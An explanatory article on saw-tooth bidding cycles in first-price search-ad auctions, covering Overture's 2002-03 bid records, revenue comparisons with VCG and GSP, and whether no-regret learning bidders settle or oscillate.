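# Saw-tooth bidding cycles in first-price ad auctions, and whether learning bidders settle or oscillate

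## How first-price ad auctions work and what it means for bids to settle

Search engines auction the advertising space beside their results. An advertiser chooses a search term, or keyword, and bids an amount per click. When someone searches for that term, the engine ranks the competing ads and shows the top few, and an advertiser pays only if a user clicks. GoTo, which later became Overture and then part of Yahoo, introduced this system in 1997 and charged each advertiser exactly what it had bid. Bids under this rule kept changing. On Overture in 2002 and 2003, the period Ostrovsky and Edelman examine in *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions*, they rose a cent at a time, collapsed and rose again in a saw-tooth cycle.

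Google introduced a different payment rule in February 2002, Overture copied it, and most search engines now use it. But first-price payment has returned elsewhere, including in Google's system for placing ads on other companies' websites, as Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz note in *Pure-Strategy Equilibrium in the Generalized First-Price Auction* (2024). Advertisers also now routinely use software that adjusts their bids based on past results. Whether these bids settle or cycle depends on the auction, and "settle" has more than one meaning.

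### Slots, clicks and payment rules

A results page has room for a few ads, each in its own slot, and users click the top slot most. The click-through rate of a slot, α, is the number of clicks it brings relative to the top slot, whose rate is 1 by convention. Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz treat 0.7 as fairly typical for the second slot. An advertiser whose value per click is v and who pays p per click in a slot with rate α earns α(v − p) for every click that the top slot would have brought. This assumes that a click is worth the same in every slot, which is a simplification but apparently not a bad one. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006) adopt it in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, citing evidence that purchase rates differ only moderately between positions.

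Three payment rules matter here. All of them give better slots to higher bids.

- In a generalized first-price auction (GFP), each winner pays its own bid per click.
- In a generalized second-price auction (GSP), each winner pays the smallest bid that would have kept its slot, which is the next bid down, give or take a cent.
- In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction (VCG), each winner pays the loss that its presence causes the other bidders.

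Edelman and colleagues consider a page with two ad slots that get 200 and 100 clicks an hour, and three advertisers who value a click at $10, $4 and $2. If all three bid their values, the hourly bills are as follows.

| Rule | $10 bidder, top slot | $4 bidder, second slot | $2 bidder, no slot | Seller's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFP | $2,000 | $400 | $0 | $2,400 |
| GSP | $800 | $200 | $0 | $1,000 |
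| VCG | $600 | $200 | $0 | $800 |

Under VCG, the $10 bidder pays $600, which is the value the other two bidders lose because it takes part. If it were absent, the $4 bidder would move up a slot and gain 100 clicks, worth $400 to it, and the $2 bidder would get 100 clicks, worth $200 to it.

The last column does not forecast revenue, because the table holds bids fixed, while advertisers would change theirs. Under GFP both winners pay their full value and earn nothing, so both will shade their bids, and how much each should shade depends on what the others bid. Under VCG bidding one's true value is optimal whatever the others bid, but under GSP it may not be. If the second slot brought 199 clicks instead of 100, the $10 bidder under GSP would earn 200 × ($10 − $4) = $1,200 by bidding $10, but 199 × ($10 − $2) = $1,592 by bidding $3 and taking the lower slot.

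Google multiplies each bid by a quality score, its estimate of how likely users are to click the ad, and ranks ads by the product. The reasoning above still holds if these scores are fixed, but it may not if they vary from one search to the next.

### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A bidder's best response is the bid that earns it the most, given the other bidders' bids. In a pure Nash equilibrium, each bidder's fixed bid is a best response to the others, so no bidder can gain by changing its bid alone.

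Suppose two bidders with values of $1.00 and 50 cents compete for a single slot, bidding in whole cents, with ties broken by a coin toss. If the weaker bidder offers 30 cents, the stronger one's best response is 31. The weaker bidder then does best with 32, and the bids keep rising until the stronger bidder is at 50 cents and the weaker one at 49. At that point the weaker bidder cannot win at a profit, and the stronger one would earn less by bidding 49, since it would then tie and win only half the time. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, describe this as the only pure Nash equilibrium, up to the size of the smallest bid step. The stronger bidder wins and pays roughly its rival's value, as it would in a second-price auction.

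With a second slot, there is no longer a resting point, because the bidder who loses the top slot still gets the other one and would rather pay almost nothing for it. Some games have no pure equilibrium, but John Nash proved that every finite game has a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which each player draws its action independently from a probability distribution and no player can gain by changing only its own distribution.

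Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and −6 for a tie. In the unique equilibrium, each player chooses each action with probability one third. Against an opponent who does this, every action yields −2 on average, so there is no reason to switch. In a mixed equilibrium like this one, play can settle only in the sense that the probabilities stop changing, while the actions still vary from round to round.

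### What a learning bidder does

Advertisers do not know each other's values, so they cannot simply calculate an equilibrium and bid accordingly. Learning software instead bids repeatedly, using the feedback it receives each time to adjust how strongly it favors each possible bid.

The standard example is the multiplicative-weights algorithm, also known as Hedge or exponential weights. For each possible bid b it keeps U(b), the total payoff that b would have earned in all the rounds so far, and then chooses b with a probability proportional to

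(1 + ε)^(U(b)/h),

where h is the largest payoff possible in a round and ε is the learning rate. With ε = 1, a bid that would have earned the maximum doubles its weight. Hartline gives a small case with two actions, where action 1 pays 1 in rounds one and two, action 2 pays 1 in rounds three and four, and both otherwise pay nothing. The probability of choosing action 1 runs 1/2, 2/3, 4/5, 2/3. The algorithm leans towards whatever has done well and leans back when the evidence turns. The randomness is essential, since an opponent could predict a deterministic rule and arrange for its next choice always to pay zero.

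The algorithm needs to know what the bids it did not place would have earned. With full feedback, the bidder can calculate this. In a first-price auction for one item, suppose a bidder knows its own value and sees that the best rival bid was 42 cents. Any bid above 42 cents would have earned the value minus the bid, and any bid below 42 cents would have earned nothing. With bandit feedback, the bidder learns only its own payoff, so it has to try other bids occasionally to learn about them. Exp3, the usual bandit version of multiplicative weights, does this and divides each payoff by the probability with which it chose that bid. This gives more weight to payoffs from rarely tried bids and makes the estimates correct on average.

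Platforms can also disclose only some of the bids. *The Role of Transparency in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Unknown Valuations* (2023) distinguishes auctions that publish every bid from auctions that publish only the winning one, where a loser learns what it had to beat but a winner learns nothing about its rivals. In practice, according to Edelman and colleagues, Yahoo let advertisers look up their competitors' bids in 2006 and Google did not.

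### Regret, and the equilibrium it leads to

The usual yardstick for a learning bidder is regret. After T rounds, bidder i's regret is

Rᵢ(T) = max over b of Σₜ [ uᵢ(b, b₋ᵢ(t)) − uᵢ(bᵢ(t), b₋ᵢ(t)) ],

where uᵢ is the bidder's payoff, bᵢ(t) is its bid in round t and b₋ᵢ(t) stands for the bids of the others in that round. In words, it is the payoff of the best single fixed bid in hindsight minus the payoff the bidder actually got. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose regret per round, Rᵢ(T)/T, goes to zero as T grows.

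Feedback affects how fast regret per auction shrinks. For k possible bids, payoffs of up to h and T auctions, Hartline gives an upper bound on regret per auction of 2h√(ln k / T) for multiplicative weights with full feedback, and of 2.63h√(k ln k / T) for Exp3, which uses only the payoff of the bid actually made. With a hundred possible bids, payoffs of up to a dollar and a million auctions, the first bound is less than half a cent per auction and the second is more than five cents.

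Regret is a lenient measure in that it compares the bidder's results with what a fixed bid would have earned against the bids its rivals actually made, ignoring how the rivals would have reacted to that bid. Kolumbus and Nisan point to data from large ad auctions in which bids are consistent with no-regret learning. This makes the model reasonable, though a lot of quite different behavior would also be consistent with it.

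If all bidders have vanishing regret, the distribution of their bids over past rounds approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria (CCE). Suppose a past round is drawn at random and each bidder is told to repeat their bid from that round. The distribution is a CCE if no bidder would prefer to commit in advance to one fixed bid instead. This is also what it means for every bidder to have no regret, and Hartline's proof that the two conditions coincide is little more than this observation. Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, but a CCE doesn't require bidders to choose independently, as a Nash equilibrium does, and bidders who learn from the same history can end up with correlated bids.

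An example from Kolumbus and Nisan shows how weak a condition coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is. Two bidders each value an item at 1 in a first-price auction. They always bid the same amount as each other, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 with equal frequency, and a coin toss decides who wins. Each earns about 0.271 per round. A fixed bid just above 0.46 would win half the rounds at a profit of nearly 0.54, for an average of about 0.27 per round. A bid just above 0.64 would win three quarters of the rounds at a profit of nearly 0.36, and a bid just above 0.73 would win every round at a profit of nearly 0.27, so both also average about 0.27. No fixed bid does better than the bidders already do, so this is a CCE. It is far from a Nash equilibrium, because in the rounds where both bid 0, either bidder could have won for certain by bidding slightly more. The seller's average price is less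 than half the price of about 1 that competition between two equal bidders should produce.

*Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier result that revenue in a CCE of a first-price auction can be even lower, at as little as 26% of the second-highest value. For any CCE, one can also construct no-regret algorithms that converge to it, if only by having them follow an agreed script and revert to ordinary learning when a bidder departs from it. The no-regret property alone therefore cannot rule out low prices, and any stronger prediction has to rely on more specific properties of the algorithm.

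### What "converge" can mean

The strongest sense in which bids can settle is last-iterate convergence, where bidders' current strategies approach an equilibrium. This is what people ordinarily mean by settled bidding. If the equilibrium is pure, an observer would see the bids stop moving.

Time-average convergence is a weaker condition. It requires the long-run frequencies of bids to approach an equilibrium, but the bids themselves may keep changing. In Kolumbus and Nisan's formal version, the distribution of all bids so far must, after an initial period, stay close to one fixed joint distribution for the rest of the run. Hartline's rock-paper-scissors game meets this condition even though play never settles. If the two players take turns best-responding to each other, starting from rock against scissors, they cycle endlessly through the six combinations that aren't ties. Each combination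 makes up a sixth of the record, so the frequencies converge to a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), while each player's choice keeps changing. Both players average 0 per round on this cycle, against −2 in the Nash equilibrium. Cycling can therefore be more profitable for the players, and in an auction that profit may reduce the seller's revenue.

The weakest sense of settling concerns only average payoffs. Each bidder's average regret goes to zero, so in the long run no fixed bid would have earned a meaningfully higher average payoff. The bid frequencies need not converge to one distribution, and if each cycle lasts longer than the one before, they can keep swinging however long the auctions continue.

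Sellers and advertisers have reason to care about different senses of settling. A seller adding up revenue over a million auctions needs only the frequencies. An advertiser has more reason to care about the current bids, and Feng and colleagues call it unsatisfactory in practice if bidders must change their strategies at every step and earn very different rewards over time.

### Why general theory does not settle the matter

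In 1964 Lloyd Shapley studied fictitious play, a learning rule under which each player best-responds to the past frequencies of the other's choices, in a game with three actions per player. Play spirals away from the game's only Nash equilibrium and ends up repeating a six-step loop. A loop that attracts a learning process in this way is called a limit cycle. Biggar and Papadimitriou recount in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) that the continuous-time form of multiplicative weights also fails to converge in this game, and that its running averages approach the same loop. Play therefore does not settle under either rule even in the weakest sense, which requires only that the average frequencies of the actions converge.

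Learning can also be chaotic, meaning that it never repeats and that a small difference at the start can change its path completely. This requires at least three dimensions. A learning process in two dimensions, such as one for two players with two actions each, must in the long run settle or cycle, but an auction with a hundred possible bids per bidder has far more than three dimensions. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (2026) lists autobidding auctions, in which software bids for advertisers under instructions such as a target return on spending, as one setting where simple learning can pass from convergence to cycles or chaos.

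After seven decades of attempts, nobody has found a learning process that a computer can carry out efficiently at each step and that reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, conjecture that none exists unless a widely believed assumption about the limits of computation is false. The conjecture is unproven, and even if it is true, learning could still work well in particular games, because the conjecture only concerns processes that must work in every game.

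Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin (2026) explain in *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* that proofs of convergence to Nash equilibrium usually rely on one of two properties. Either the game has a potential function, a single quantity that rises whenever one player improves its own payoff, or the gradients of the players' payoffs satisfy a monotonicity condition. Several standard models of the first-price auction have neither property, so the general guarantees do not apply, and researchers need a separate proof that bids settle for each auction, and often for each algorithm.

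## Overture, 2002 to 2003: the saw-tooth in the bid records

In Overture's records for 2002 and 2003, bids on most keywords never settled. Advertisers were competing for several slots in a first-price auction, and they could see each other's bids and change their own at any time.

Overture ran its own search page, but it estimated that more than 90 percent of the people who saw its listings saw them on other sites, according to Search Engine Watch (2002). Overture's *Form 10-K* (2003), its annual report for 2002, names MSN and Yahoo among these partner sites, which typically carried only the top three to five listings for each keyword. An advertiser that slipped a place or two could therefore lose much of its audience. Overture had about 80,000 advertisers at the end of 2002, and its revenue that year was $668 million, more than double the year before.

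Ties went to whoever had been bidding on the term longest. Since March 2001, the minimum for new bids had been 5 cents. Each listing on the results page showed its "cost to advertiser", so anyone could look up a rival's bid. Bid changes took effect almost immediately.

These rules gave advertisers reason to keep changing their bids, because they had to pay more to retake a lost place and could often pay less without losing the one they had. Search Engine Watch gives the example of three bids at 68, 62 and 60 cents, where the top advertiser could drop to 63 cents and stay on top. Some of these "bid gaps" were large. Los Angeles Business Journal's *Overture's Dominance of Industry Faces Big Threats* describes GMAC Insurance paying $5.58 a click for second place on "auto insurance" while the third-place advertiser paid $3.07. *Automatic advertising campaign management in an online marketplace*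 (Singh and Davis, 2003), a patent application by Overture, notes that some advertisers checked and adjusted their bids several times a day, and that some had several employees for the job. Outside firms were already selling software to do this work.

### Software that climbed a cent at a time

Ostrovsky and Edelman describe such an autobidder. The advertiser entered the most it would pay for a click on a given keyword, and the software raised the bid in one-cent steps to get the highest position available within that maximum. It also cut the bid whenever a lower one would keep the position. For example, if an advertiser was paying 80 cents for first position and the next bid was 60 cents, the software lowered the bid to 61. It did not take into account the tradeoff between cheaper clicks in a lower position and more expensive clicks in a higher one.

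Ostrovsky and Edelman write that this software apparently came from Overture, and possibly from outside developers as well. Accounts from the time suggest that the outside software was responsible for most of the gradual bid increases. Overture launched its own tool, Auto Bidding, on June 26, 2002. ClickZ's *Google and Overture* explains that advertisers who chose it paid one cent more than the next bidder's maximum, whereas until then everyone had paid exactly what they bid. Auto Bidding therefore did not have to raise bids gradually.

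On launch day, an advertiser posting as damageinc (2002) worked through a case with three advertisers in *I think there is a flaw in Overture's AutoBid Tool Logic*. A had a maximum bid of $1.00, B had a maximum of 99 cents, and C had a fixed bid of 5 cents. The question was whether A and B would keep bidding each other up to a dollar and dropping back to 6 cents forever. Overture confirmed that A would pay $1.00 and B would pay 6 cents. A may not like this, but the prices stay the same until someone changes a bid.

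Others in the same discussion attributed the climbing bids to bid-management software, and one complained of the "one cent tit-for-tat" it produced. In July another advertiser in damageinc's thread recalled bidding wars that usually reached $15 a click by the end of the day. Under Auto Bidding, this advertiser set a maximum one cent below the main competitor's, stayed in second place all day and paid half as much per click on average.

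Auto Bidding was optional, so from late June 2002 Overture ran a mixture of first-price and second-price payment, and the cycles continued. Makers of outside software soon adapted their products to move an advertiser's maximum up and down all day, as the products had done with fixed bids.

### One tooth of the saw

Ostrovsky and Edelman's example has two advertisers, who value a click at 60 and 80 cents, and a minimum bid of 5 cents. Suppose the 60-cent advertiser bids its full value. The 80-cent advertiser bids 61 and takes the top slot. The 60-cent advertiser can't go higher without losing money, so it drops to 5 cents, which still buys the lower slot. Now the 80-cent advertiser has no reason to pay 61 and drops to 6. The 60-cent advertiser bids 7, and the two keep outbidding each other by a penny until the 80-cent advertiser is at 61 again. There is a formal proof that no pair of fixed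 bids can end this process.

In this story the 60-cent advertiser competes for the top slot until the bid reaches its value. The software would do this if the advertiser had entered 60 cents as its maximum, but an advertiser that maximized its profit would stop at a much lower bid. Suppose the second slot brings 77.7 percent as many clicks as the top one, the figure Ostrovsky and Edelman use in their revenue estimate. At 5 cents a click, the second slot earns the 60-cent advertiser 0.777 × 55 = 42.7 cents for every click the top slot would have brought. The top slot earns it 60 − b cents per click at a bid of b cents, which is more only when b is below about 17. The peak of the cycle could therefore be far below what a click is worth to either advertiser.

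Ostrovsky and Edelman chart the top bids on keyword 24 in their data every 15 minutes from 12:15 a.m. to 2:15 p.m. on July 18, 2002. They mark three points on the chart.

- At A, both leading advertisers are below their maximums, and their software starts to outbid the other by a cent at a time.
- At B, the bids reach one advertiser's maximum. Its software can no longer win first place, so it looks for savings instead.
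- At C, that advertiser has cut its bid to one cent above the third-place bid. Its rival can now hold first place for one cent more than that, so it comes down too, and the climb begins again.

A companion chart of the same keyword over a week shows the peaks recurring at irregular intervals. Ostrovsky and Edelman found this pattern on most keywords at most times.

*Bidding for Sponsored Link Advertisements at Internet Search Engines* (Edelman, 2006) reproduces some of the raw entries for keyword 24 from a month earlier, June 17. Four advertisers were bidding. At 6:30 in the morning their bids were between $5.91 and $5.96, and by 11:45 at night the highest was $10.02, an average rise of one cent roughly every two and a half minutes. Then, within the same quarter of an hour, one advertiser went from $10.00 to $5.12 and another from $10.02 to $5.13. Auto Bidding started nine days later, so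 it can't have caused this cycle. The entries fit an advertiser's account in damageinc's thread that bidding wars among four contenders normally ended with the top three cutting their bids to close the gap above fourth place.

### What a cycle costs

While the bids cycle, the advertiser who values the top slot most holds it only about half the time, and less if more than two are competing for it. In the 60-and-80-cent example, the two slots together produce 80 + 0.777 × 60 = 126.6 cents of value for every click on the top slot when the 80-cent advertiser is on top, and 122.2 cents when the order is reversed. If the order is wrong half the time, the average loss is about 2.2 cents, or less than 2 percent. The loss is larger when the advertisers' values are further apart or when the top slot is much better than the next. Ostrovsky and Edelman count the time, software and consultants' fees that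 advertisers spend on adjusting their bids as a further loss. They also suggest that users lose out if the advertisers who are willing to pay more tend to have the more relevant sites.

For Overture the main question was revenue. Ostrovsky and Edelman begin with a simple case, in which two advertisers with values V_a and V_b, where V_a is the higher, compete for a single slot with a minimum price of ε. If bids climb from ε to V_b and spend equal time at each step, the average price per click is

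(V_b + ε)/2.

In a second-price auction, both advertisers would bid their values and the winner would pay V_b. With V_b at 60 cents and ε at 5 cents, the seller would earn 60 cents a click, compared with an average of 32.5 cents under cycling, so cycling costs the seller nearly half its revenue.

One slot is a poor model of the problem, though. Bidders who best-respond to each other over a single slot settle with the winner paying about V_b, so the formula describes a loss only if bidding software cycles even though cycling would not raise the bidder's profit.

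With two slots the cycling makes sense, but then the revenue comparison can go the other way. Suppose again that both bids climb together from ε to V_b, and let the second slot bring α clicks for every click on the top one. The first-price auction earns (1 + α)(V_b + ε)/2 on average. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rules, the top advertiser pays V_b for each of the 1 − α clicks that its presence costs its rival and ε for each of the rest, and the rival pays ε for each of its α clicks. The total is

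(1 − α)V_b + 2αε.

The two auctions earn the same when α is one third, whatever V_b and ε are. When α is higher, the cycling auction earns more. With α at 0.777, V_b still at 60 cents and ε still at 5, it earns 57.8 cents and VCG earns 21.2. VCG earns more only if clicks drop steeply from slot to slot or more bidders compete for the lower slots.

### The revenue estimate

Yahoo gave Ostrovsky and Edelman the time and amount of every bid in 1,000 top keyword markets from June 15, 2002 to June 14, 2003. Edelman counts 18,634,347 bids from 10,475 bidders, or about 51 bids per keyword per day.

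1. Take each advertiser's highest bid in a given week as its value per click for that week. A longer period might miss a change in value, and a shorter one might miss the peak of the cycle.
2. Assume that under VCG every advertiser would bid this value.
3. Assume that clicks fall with position in the same way for every advertiser and keyword. The second ad gets 77.7 percent as many clicks as the first, the tenth gets 7.8 percent, and ads below the tenth get none.
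4. For each keyword, divide the revenue VCG would have earned by the revenue the actual bids earned. The data don't include the number of searches, but it cancels out of the ratio.

| VCG revenue as a ratio of actual revenue | All keywords | Keywords with 10 or more bidders on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Median | 0.68 | 1.06 |
| 90th percentile | 0.92 | 1.13 |
| Average by keyword | 0.66 | 1.07 |
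| Average by click | 0.76 | 1.09 |

Averaging by keyword assumes that every keyword brought Overture the same revenue, and averaging by click assumes that every keyword had the same traffic. By either average, VCG would have earned much less than the cycling auction across all keywords, but somewhat more on the popular ones.

Ostrovsky and Edelman consider the popular keywords the relevant group, because the number of bidders on valuable keywords was growing and many keywords had since become more crowded than any in the data. This forecast is reasonable, and crowding removes a problem with VCG. VCG charges an advertiser for the clicks it takes from others, so when there are fewer bidders than slots, the lowest slots sell for the minimum and the prices above them fall too.

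It is a weaker argument about what cycling cost Overture in 2002 and 2003. The popular keywords made up at most about 11 percent of all keywords, since nine tenths of them had ratios of at least 0.95 and only a tenth of all keywords had ratios above 0.92. On the keyword averages, they would have needed to bring in more than four fifths of Overture's revenue for VCG just to break even. They may well have brought in more than their share, but four fifths is a lot for such a small group.

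Ostrovsky and Edelman also argue that their estimates are lower bounds, since advertisers never bid above their values and the highest bid in a week may be below them. The 17-cent calculation above supports this, since a profit-maximizing bidder's peak can be less than a third of its value. But the argument is less secure after June 26, 2002, because an advertiser using Auto Bidding could enter a maximum that it did not expect to pay. One advertiser in damageinc's thread reported a competitor who had entered $50, the most Overture allowed, on many terms. Others planned to bid just under a rival's maximum to push up its costs, which has little to do with what a click was worth to them. Ostrovsky and Edelman do not separate such maximums from fixed bids. Where the records contain them, the method may overstate both advertisers' values and what Overture collected.

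The click rates could also be inaccurate. They come from a 2004 study of ad rankings, but many of Overture's partners showed only the top few listings. Clicks may therefore have dropped more sharply after the third or fifth place than the estimate assumes, which would generally favor VCG on keywords with enough bidders.

The choice of alternative auction matters even more. In a September 2005 draft, Ostrovsky and Edelman used the same bids and click rates to compare Overture's revenue with that of a generalized second-price auction (GSP) in which everyone bids their value. The ratio of GSP revenue to Overture's revenue averaged 1.21 across keywords, with a median of 1.17. They concluded that Overture would have earned over 14 percent more, which at 2005 revenues might be worth more than $400 million a year. But bidding one's value is often not optimal under GSP, as the draft acknowledges,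 and the published version keeps only the comparison with VCG. The same records therefore show the average keyword's revenue rising 21 percent or falling 34 percent, depending on which auction replaces the cycling one. They clearly show the cycling but don't establish how much it cost Overture.

### Rankings on Google and Yahoo in 2005

By 2005 both Google and Yahoo used second-price rules, so advertisers no longer had a reason to lower their bids to just above the next one. To find out whether bidding had settled, Ostrovsky and Edelman recorded the ads for ten keywords on both sites about every seven minutes from March 23 to April 4, 2005. They had no bid data for this period, so they measured how long the same advertiser stayed on top. If advertisers bid what a click was worth to them, the top ad should rarely change.

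The median streak on each site was 14 minutes, which is only two observations in a row. Ostrovsky and Edelman find it hard to believe that the value of a click changes that often. Because they could not see changes between observations, the true streaks may have been even shorter.

But the 14-minute figure makes the rankings look less stable than they were. It is a median over streaks, and a keyword whose top ad changes constantly contributes hundreds of them, while a stable keyword contributes a handful. On Yahoo, only two of the ten keywords had a median as short as 14 minutes. Six had medians of more than three hours, and on "car rent" Travelocity stayed on top for the whole period. Google was less stable, with a median of 14 minutes on six of the ten keywords.

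Even a keyword with short streaks may have a clear leader. Ostrovsky and Edelman list 15 consecutive streaks for "arthritis" on Google, where the median streak was 14 minutes. One advertiser, StudyForKneePain.com, was on top for 2,691 of the 2,740 minutes, or 98 percent of the time. Kaiser Permanente displaced it seven times, but StudyForKneePain.com was back on top at the next observation each time. Ostrovsky and Edelman suggest that StudyForKneePain.com used fast software and Kaiser Permanente used something slower or bid by hand. "Mesothelioma" on Yahoo looks much more like the old cycle. Two sites swapped the top place every 7 to 21 minutes, and one of them led 58 percent of the time in a sample of about three hours.

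Without the bids, nobody can tell whether these changes came from a saw-tooth. The 2005 draft mentions that some of the reordering on Google might reflect fluctuations in click-through rates, which affected rankings there. Advertisers also had a reason to keep changing their bids under the new payment rule. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bid Jamming* (2005) describes a tactic then in use on Yahoo. The leading advertiser has bid $25 and the next bid is $5, so the leader pays $5.01. A newcomer bids $24.99, which puts it in second place at $5.01 a click and raises the leader's price to $25. The leader's obvious reply is to drop to $24.98, which gives it second place at $5.01 and leaves the newcomer on top paying $24.99. The top ad has changed, although neither advertiser's value for a click has.

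## Two bidders and two slots: why no pair of fixed bids is stable

Two bidders and two slots are enough to produce a saw-tooth like Overture's. The stronger bidder values a click at v and the weaker one at w, with v ≥ w. The minimum bid is r, and bids move in steps of ε, which was one cent on Overture. In each round the top slot brings one click and the lower slot brings α clicks, where α is between 0 and 1. A bidder who values a click at s and bids b earns s − b per round in the top slot and α(s − b) in the lower. If the bids are equal, a coin toss decides who gets the top slot, and each bidder earns (1 + α)(s − b)/2 on average. Kolumbus and Nisan study this auction with α = 0.5 and no minimum bid.

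### The proof

If the two bids differ, the bidder in the lower slot would keep that slot with any smaller bid, so it does best there by bidding r. The bidder in the top slot then needs only r + ε to stay on top. The only unequal bids that could be stable are therefore r and r + ε. But the bidder at r can jump over its rival by bidding r + 2ε. Its payoff changes from α(s − r) to s − r − 2ε, which is an improvement whenever

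(1 − α)(s − r) > 2ε.

The left side is the value of the extra clicks in the top slot at the minimum price, and the right side is the cost of two bid steps. Both bidders value a click at w or more, so the inequality holds for both if it holds for w.

If the two bids are equal at some b, either bidder can take the top slot outright by adding ε. This pays if (1 − α)(s − b) > 2ε, so when b = r the condition is the same as before. A tie above r can last only if b is within 2ε/(1 − α) of what a click is worth to each bidder. At such a high price the weaker bidder earns at most (1 + α)ε/(1 − α) per round, and it could have α(w − r) by dropping to r. It is better off dropping whenever

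α(1 − α)(w − r) > (1 + α)ε.

When both inequalities hold, for every pair of fixed bids at least one bidder would gain by changing its bid, so the auction has no pure Nash equilibrium.

The inequalities are easy to satisfy. With a 5-cent minimum bid, one-cent steps and a second slot that brings 77.7 percent as many clicks as the first, they hold once a click is worth 16 cents to the weaker bidder. Bids can be stable if a click is worth 12 cents or less to that bidder. The weaker bidder then stays at 5 cents and the stronger one bids 5 or 6, because the first slot's extra clicks do not justify bidding more.

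Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz give a shorter version of this argument in words. They add that fixed quality scores would leave the conclusion largely the same, although scores that vary from search to search can reverse it. Breaking ties by coin toss doesn't matter much either. Overture gave the higher slot to whichever tied bidder had been bidding longer. The other bidder, left in the lower slot, gains by dropping to r or, if the tie is already at r, by adding a cent.

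### Why a single slot is different

With a single slot, α is zero and the proof fails at the step where the lower bidder drops to r. A bidder without a slot pays nothing, so it earns zero at both r and w − ε and has no reason to lower its bid. If it stays at w − ε, the stronger bidder has to bid w to be sure of winning. This is the resting point of 50 and 49 cents in the earlier single-slot example.

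With a second slot, the lower bidder pays α times its bid in every round, so it drops to the minimum bid, and the stronger bidder then has no reason to bid w. Even a second slot that gets few clicks has this effect if the weaker bidder values a click highly enough. For example, if the second slot gets a tenth as many clicks as the top one and bids move in one-cent steps, a value 13 cents above the minimum bid is enough.

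This comparison depends on bids coming in whole cents. If bids could take any value, a single-slot auction would also have no pure equilibrium when the bidders' values differ, because the stronger bidder would want the lowest bid above its rival's, and no such bid exists. Whole-cent bids remove this problem, but the two-slot auction is still unstable.

We can also think of both bidders as already having the α clicks of the lower slot and competing for the remaining 1 − α. The winner pays its full bid, and the loser pays α times its own bid. *All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2008) analyzes competitions of this kind, in which losers also pay. The theory doesn't cover a first-price auction for one item, because the loser pays nothing, but it does cover auctions in which losers pay any positive fraction of their bids, as they do here because of the second slot.

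The instability also comes from using one bid to price both slots. Dütting, Fischer and Parkes (2013), in *Expressiveness and Robustness of First-Price Position Auctions*, show that a first-price auction with a separate bid for each slot always has an efficient pure equilibrium whose payments equal those of a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction. If two bidders each value a click at $1 and α is 0.5, then in this equilibrium both bid 50 cents for the top slot and nothing for the lower one. Each earns 50 cents per round whichever slot it gets. The bidder in the top slot can't lower its bid without losing the slot, and the bidder in the lower slot could move up only by paying more than the extra clicks are worth.

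Dütting and colleagues also note that the ordinary auction with one bid per advertiser does have an equilibrium if each bidder knows only the distribution of its rivals' values. That assumption suits rivals who meet once better than Overture's advertisers, who could watch each other all day.

### The best-response cycle

If the bidders take turns and each chooses its best response to the other's current bid, they never stop. A bidder can outbid its rival by one step or fall back to r and take the lower slot. The top slot at a price of b earns it s − b, and the fallback earns α(s − r), so competing is worthwhile until the price reaches

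b = (1 − α)s + αr.

The weaker bidder reaches its limit first, so bids peak at about (1 − α)w + αr. The weaker bidder then drops to r, the stronger bidder follows it down to r + ε, and the climb starts again. The height of the saw-tooth is (1 − α)(w − r), which is the weaker bidder's profit from the top slot's extra clicks at the minimum price r.

A third advertiser would shrink the cycle. If it bids its value per click, z, the other two can no longer get the lower slot for r and have to pay slightly more than z. The cycle then runs from about z to (1 − α)w + αz.

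Suppose v = w = $1, α = 0.5 and r = 0. When the rival bids 30 cents, a bidder earns 69 cents by bidding 31 and 50 cents by dropping to zero, so it bids 31. When the rival bids 50 cents, bidding 51 would earn only 49 cents, so the bidder drops to zero. Bids spend about equal time at each cent between 0 and 50, so the average bid is about 25 cents. The two slots together bring 1.5 clicks per round, so the seller collects about 37.5 cents per round.

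VCG would collect 50 cents here. In general, the cycle earns less than VCG by

(1 − α)²(w − r)/2

per round, which is small when the slots are similar. With the 60- and 80-cent advertisers from the Overture example, whose cycle peaks at about 17 cents, the seller earns 19.8 cents per round, against 21.2 under VCG and 57.8 if they climb all the way to 60 cents. So the cycling auction can earn slightly less than VCG or nearly three times as much, depending on where the bidders stop.

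In the $1 example, two bidders with equal values each earn an average of 56.25 cents per round over the cycle. Kolumbus and Nisan show that bidders earn exactly this payoff in a coarse correlated equilibrium where they always match each other's bid and the shared bid is spread evenly between 0 and 50 cents. The best fixed bid against such a rival is 25 cents, which also earns 56.25 cents. The cycle has the same long-run bid frequencies, apart from the one-cent gap between the bidders, so each could keep cycling with practically no regret.

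This is no longer true when the values are unequal. If the stronger bidder's value is $2 and the weaker one's is still $1, the cycle again peaks at 50 cents, and the stronger bidder earns about $1.31 per round. It could earn $1.50 by bidding 50 cents and staying there, because at that price the weaker bidder prefers the lower slot. Cutting the bid after the rival drops to the lower slot is the best response at that moment, but it leads the rival to compete for the top slot again. The cycle therefore depends on bidders who look only one move ahead, or whose values are close enough that holding the top slot is not worth the price.

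### Why Overture's software climbed higher

The autobidder that Ostrovsky and Edelman describe did not account for this drop-out point. If both advertisers entered their true values as maximums, bidding would keep rising until the price reached w.

In the $1 example, the peak rises from 50 cents to $1 and the average bid from 25 cents to 50 cents. The seller earns 75 cents per round, twice what it earns from best-responding bidders and 50% more than under VCG. Each advertiser earns 37.5 cents, less than the 50 cents it would have earned by bidding the minimum and never competing for the top slot.

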